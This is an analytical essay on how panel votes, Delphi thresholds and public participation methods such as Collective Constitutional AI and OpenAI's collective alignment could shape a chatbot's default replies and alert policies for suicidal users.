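Researchers who write mental health first aid guidelines have long used something close to a veto. The guidelines tell friends and relatives how to help someone until professional help arrives or the crisis passes. *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* points out that nobody can run a trial that randomly assigns families to do particular things for a suicidal relative. The researchers therefore use Delphi studies, in which panels rate statements over several rounds.

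For *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour* (Ross, Kelly and Jorm, 2014), the researchers collected advice from websites, books, courses and journal articles, and turned it into statements that each described one clear action. "Talk to the suicidal person in a private place" qualified, but "Try to connect with the suicidal person" was too vague. Then 41 suicide prevention professionals and 35 advocates who had themselves been suicidal rated online how important each statement was.

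A statement entered the guidelines if at least 80% of each panel rated it essential or important. If only one panel reached 80%, or both fell between 70% and 80%, the panellists rated it again after seeing both panels' results beside their own earlier answers. The researchers dropped any statement that failed a second time. Of 436 statements, 164 passed.

Counting each panel separately matters most when one panel is small. *Development of mental health first aid guidelines for panic attacks* had a panel of 50 professionals and a panel of only six people who had experienced panic attacks. In a pooled vote with an 80% threshold, 45 of the professionals could have passed a statement that all six opposed. If each panel had to reach 80%, two of the six could have blocked a statement that all 50 professionals supported. This would give two people a lot of power, though their views may not be typical.

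The organisers also decide which groups get a panel. *Development of guidelines to assist organisations to support employees returning to work* gave one to employers. Relatives have been less well represented, mostly because they are hard to recruit. *Development of mental health first aid guidelines for deliberate non-suicidal self-injury* started with three carers, had one left after the first round, and excluded the carers' later answers. The first edition of the suicide guidelines, *Development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour* (Kelly, Jorm and colleagues, 2008), recruited six carers and ten people who had been suicidal, and ended up combining the two groups' ratings. Ross and colleagues left carers out altogether, so the relatives who might have wanted more intervention had no vote.

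The people with lived experience were not a representative sample either. Ross and colleagues recruited them through advocacy organisations and support websites, and *Helping someone with problem drug use* accepted former drug users and carers only if they had an advocacy role. Separate panels stop professionals from outvoting advocates, but they don't make the advocates more typical of people with lived experience.

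The 80% threshold is a convention. *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines*, a study on supporting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people with suicidal thoughts, used a single panel and required 90%. Even so, 172 of its 301 statements passed, a larger share than in the study by Ross and colleagues.

### What the panels disagreed about

The two panels in the 2014 suicide study mostly agreed. Across the 416 first-round statements, the correlation between their ratings was 0.92, where 1 would mean the ratings rose and fell in perfect step. Ross and colleagues do not report how many statements reached the 80% line with only one panel, but it was at most about a fifth. All of those statements went to a second vote, which covered about 80 of the first-round statements in total.

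A high correlation can still hide a disagreement. If people with lived experience had rated every statement exactly 20 points lower than the professionals did, the correlation would have been perfect, and many statements would have failed on one panel only. Some of the actual gaps were about that size or larger:

| Advice to the person helping | Professionals who rated it essential or important | People with lived experience who did |
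|---|---|---|
| Ask directly how, when and where the person intends to die | 95% | 76% |
| Ask whether the person has ever made a suicide plan | 92% | 79% |
| Know that suicidal thoughts are temporary | 83% | 64% |
| Keep in mind that too many questions can cause anxiety | 69% | 85% |
| Remind the person that they are loved and would be missed | 33% | 76% |

Professionals wanted the helper to find out how urgent the danger was, while people who had been suicidal cared more about how the conversation felt. A chatbot's developer has to weigh the same priorities when deciding how many questions the model should ask before it offers comfort. Telling a suicidal user that she is loved is awkward for a chatbot, because it usually has no information about who would miss her.

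These panels came from English-speaking countries. In *Cultural adaptation of the mental health first aid guidelines for depression*, a Chinese study, the correlation between professionals' ratings and those of a joint panel of patients and carers was only 0.53. The researchers thought this was probably because they had left the least popular English-language statements out of the questionnaire, which narrows the range of ratings and lowers the correlation. But they also found that the professionals tended to underestimate what people with depression could do, and saw no need to seek advice from people who had recovered. A company with one default for the whole world should not assume that an Australian or American result holds everywhere.

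### An invented vote on alerts

The numbers in this example are invented. A company asks 60 mental health professionals and 20 people who have been through a suicidal crisis whether its chatbot should alert a user's contact without the user's consent when the user seems to be in serious danger. Of the professionals, 57 (95%) approve, compared with 9 (45%) of the people with lived experience.

If the company pools the votes, approval is (57 + 9) ÷ (60 + 20) = 66 ÷ 80 = 82.5%. The alert passes an 80% threshold even though most of the people who know what such a crisis is like voted against it. Other rules give other results:

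| Rule | Figure that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled vote, 80% needed | 82.5% | Passes |
| Separate panels, 80% needed in each | 95% and 45% | Fails |
| Average of the two panels, 80% needed | 70% | Fails |
| Average of the two panels, simple majority | 70% | Passes |
| Last word for people with lived experience, simple majority | 45% | Fails |

The pooled result depends on recruitment as well as opinion. If w is the professionals' share of the voters, pooled approval is:

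0.95w + 0.45(1 − w)

Pooled approval reaches 80% when w is 0.7. A company that wants the alert can therefore get it approved without changing anyone's mind, by making sure that more than 70% of the voters are professionals. If the company had recruited 40 people with lived experience and the same 45% of them (18 people) had approved, pooled approval would have been 75 out of 100 and the alert would have failed.

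Separate panels remove that problem, but their results are more affected by chance. Nine out of 20 is so far below 80% that luck is unlikely to explain it, but luck matters a good deal when results are closer to 80%. If 70% of all people with lived experience approved of a safeguard, about one random panel of 20 in every four would still reach the 80% needed to pass it.

A real vote might not split like this. The panels in the 2014 study agreed most closely on confidentiality, with a correlation of 0.98. But the study's statements on confidentiality were about what a friend should keep secret, and people may feel differently about a company that reads their messages and contacts someone they know.

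The 11 people who voted no may also have had different reasons. Some might oppose any alert, while others might accept one if they were warned first and it went to a person they had chosen. The company could put such versions of the alert to both panels in a second round, as Delphi researchers do with statements that panellists find ambiguous, and one might pass.

### What a veto leaves in place

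When a first aid statement fails, the researchers leave it out and the friend giving first aid uses her own judgement. A chatbot has to do something when a user mentions suicide, so if a proposal fails, the chatbot keeps doing what it did before.

Suppose the company in the example already sends alerts without consent, and asks the same 80 people whether it should stop. If nobody has changed their mind, 11 of the 20 people with lived experience vote to stop, and so do 3 of the 60 professionals. Both panels fall well short of 80%, so the alerts continue. The same opinions would also keep alerts out of a product that lacks them. In both cases the original default decides the outcome, and an engineer may have chosen it in a hurry.

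Each additional group with a veto makes change harder. If each group approves four out of five proposals and decides independently, two groups will both approve 64% of proposals, and five groups will all approve only 33%. Real groups agree more often than that because some proposals are plainly good. Making change harder is acceptable if the existing default is harmless, but it is a serious problem if the model currently changes the subject when someone mentions suicide, which almost nobody wants.

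A company could reduce this drawback by asking the panels to rank several complete options, including the existing default. It could also give the default an expiry date, so that those who like it have a reason to negotiate. Vetoes make most sense for measures that are hard to undo, such as telling a third party, like a user's mother, that the user is suicidal.

### Letting each user choose

User settings avoid much of this, because the 9 people in the example who want alerts could turn them on and the other 11 could leave them off. Settings work well for the tone of a reply, how often a helpline message appears after the first time, and whether to name a contact. But OpenAI writes in *Collective alignment* (2025) that "the defaults of a model are powerful", and many people will never open the settings page. Those who find menus difficult or don't know the option exists will get whatever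 the company chose.

A user's alert setting may be least reliable during a crisis. A woman who chose alerts in March may switch them off an hour before a suicide attempt in June, and it is hard to say which decision the company should respect. One compromise is to delay any reduction in protection. British gambling sites do this with deposit limits, which customers can lower at once but must wait at least 24 hours to raise. The woman should still be able to remove a particular contact immediately, because she may have just discovered that he is dangerous.

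Settings also fail when the person who controls them is not the one at risk. Protections do little for a 13-year-old if she can turn them all off, but if only her parents can, they may be the people she needs protection from. A man who tells a chatbot that he plans to hurt his wife cannot waive her safety by changing a setting. Even Trans Lifeline makes an exception for threats to others.

OpenAI suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different outlook. A user could then choose one set instead of working through twenty switches. This would help people who know what they want, but the company would still have to write the sets and pick one for everyone who didn't choose.

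### Trying out a rule before voting on it

People who vote on a sentence in a behaviour policy may not know what replies it will produce. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in 19 online workshops with OpenAI and nine American mental health experts, held between January and April 2024. The experts sorted example conversations into categories, then drafted and voted on rules for the model. They could not test the rules because they had no model that followed them. One expert warned that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The group also spent a lot of time arguing about wording.

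In response, the researchers built PolicyPad, a shared document with a language model attached. A group drafts a policy together, and each member can rerun an example conversation under the latest draft to see how the model's reply changes. If the group rewrites one of the model's replies, the software suggests a rule that would lead to a reply like the rewritten one.

The researchers tested PolicyPad with ten mental health experts and twelve legal experts in eight small groups. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler version. Of the statements written in PolicyPad, 40 (52%) were new compared with published policies, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, as were 10 (18%) of those written in the simpler version. The researchers used a language model to rule out statements that were probably not new, and two people judged the rest. They agreed only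 moderately at first, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

Experts who rated policies by other groups in their field agreed with the new rules about as much as with the others, so a new rule is not necessarily better. Still, several of the new rules look useful. One mental health group wanted the model to explain early when it would break confidentiality, then ask whether the user had any questions about that. Another wanted it to give crisis numbers with very little text around them. The confidentiality rule would improve almost any alert, whoever receives it.

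PolicyPad is better at producing ideas than at revealing disagreement. The experts accepted every rule the software suggested and rarely challenged one another directly, which the researchers think may have been out of politeness. They did disagree about whether a chatbot should act like a therapist. Some thought it could be a temporary solution for people on long waiting lists. Delphi panellists rate statements privately, so they can more easily keep disagreeing with a confident professor.

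Feng and colleagues also had no panel of people with lived experience. Experts needed at least two years of client-facing work and had to have completed or begun an advanced degree. The researchers suggest that other affected people, such as parents, could hold parallel sessions and that organisers could then combine the results. A developer could have clinicians and suicide attempt survivors write separate drafts, show both groups a mock-up of the message a contact would receive, and put the competing drafts to a vote by panel.

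### A constitution from the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, have tried asking the general public instead. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it, and they screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. Participants wrote 1,127 statements, and the organisers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

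The organisers also removed statements that training alone could not implement, such as one saying the AI should report illegal activity. They would presumably have removed a statement about alerting a relative for the same reason. The method can therefore help decide what a model says to a suicidal user, but not whether the company should contact anybody.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement received a score called group-aware consensus:

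score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement would reach with 85% support in each group. A statement with 99% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.59 and fail, even if the first group were much larger, so low support in either group works like a soft veto. If the two panels in the invented example were the two groups, the alert would score 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.43. The researchers chose the cut-off only to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, which was 95.

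The score protects people who vote alike on many subjects, but a small group with one shared experience may not vote that way. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 participants had recently been suicidal, were spread evenly across the two groups, and all rejected a statement everyone else liked. Agreement would be 97% in each group, and the statement would score 0.94. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and for a minority like this one it is, even though Huang and colleagues chose their score partly to prevent a "tyranny of the majority".

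Even so, disabled people did fairly well. The public's constitution included a principle favouring replies that are accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities, while Anthropic's had no specific focus on accessibility. The researchers trained a model on each constitution. The one trained on the public's version showed less bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, and did about as well as the other on language and maths. This is encouraging, but the majority had to give up very little to endorse something a minority needs, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when the two groups want different things.

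The researchers did not directly measure how closely the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that this was still an open question for such models in general. The researchers also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. That is a serious gap for crisis replies, because almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should respect privacy and protect life, and these two principles can conflict.

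### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI asked people to judge replies rather than write principles. In research it published in August 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each one, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the *Model Spec*. The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

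Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It also says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the *Model Spec*. The ban on encouraging self-harm and the reminder that help exists are root rules, the highest rank, so the public has least influence over the part of the policy that matters most in a crisis. There are good reasons to protect those rules from a bad vote, but this process only lets more people advise OpenAI.

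A statement in a Delphi study needs the support of 80% of each panel, whereas OpenAI's 80% is an average over many people and many prompts. A small group of people could therefore disagree with the *Model Spec* on every prompt that concerned them and hardly change the average.

The data also contain very little about small groups. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) publishes criteria that participants wrote or rated for 986 of the prompts, with about 17 people per prompt. If 5% of participants had suicidal thoughts in the past year, each prompt would have had fewer than one such person on average. All participants also had to be able to read English.

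Hitzig and colleagues released a full version of the criteria, which keeps conflicting views, and a core version, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other. They warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants. In a follow-up study, the two versions predicted the crowd's average ranking of new replies about equally well, matching 75% and 76% of the comparisons. But a test against the average cannot show whether the core version has dropped something that only a few people needed.

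The full version's scoring gives unusual views much more influence. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10, and its weight grew with the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it, so a criterion rated by sixteen people counted for only twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. An autistic participant who wrote in a need nobody else had thought of would still affect the score, but so would someone with a baseless idea. Hitzig and colleagues accept that there is no single correct way to combine preferences, and that each method favours some people over others.

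Another way to help a minority that feels strongly is to let people put more votes on the issues they care about most. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* describes a team that gave participants tokens to distribute among many statements. A woman whose family is dangerous could put all her tokens on opposing alerts to relatives, while people with milder views spread theirs around. An organised campaign could also concentrate its tokens this way. Many teams in the programme also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, which is a reason to ask more than once before setting a default that people will live with for years.

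### Can participation serve as cover?

Some critics think exercises like these mainly help the organisation that runs them. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". She classed consultation as a form of tokenism, along with giving a few hand-picked people seats on a board that can outvote them. In *Participation is not a design fix for machine learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and colleagues apply a similar argument to AI and warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a system look fairer than it is.

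The charge fits parts of the collective alignment work. OpenAI chose the prompts, supplied the replies, built the model that interpreted the *Model Spec* and decided which changes to accept. It then announced that the people it surveyed "largely agree with the Spec". A participant who disagreed with half of the Spec is still counted among the 1,000 people cited in that announcement, and she has no way to withdraw.

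The main reply is that people can improve a product without having power over it. Mihalcea and colleagues write that participation helps developers anticipate harms early and makes technologies more acceptable. Early warning helps even when the company makes every decision. Sharon Maxwell had no vote on the Tessa chatbot, yet the eating disorders charity took it down within a day of seeing her screenshots. Greater acceptance is a more doubtful benefit, because people may accept a safeguard more readily after a company has asked for their views, whether or not the company acted on them.

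Defenders can also point out that the public's constitution led to a measurably different model, and that OpenAI published its data, so outsiders can look for disagreements that it played down. If people refused to take part until the company handed over power, its staff and the clinicians they choose would make the decisions at least until then.

The critics are right that input is not consent, but that is a reason to limit what the company may claim afterwards and only a weak reason not to ask. A company can also make it harder to use participation as cover by publishing its decision rule before anyone votes and each group's results afterwards. In the invented example, a company that had promised to count the panels separately could not quietly switch to the pooled figure of 82.5% after seeing the 45%.
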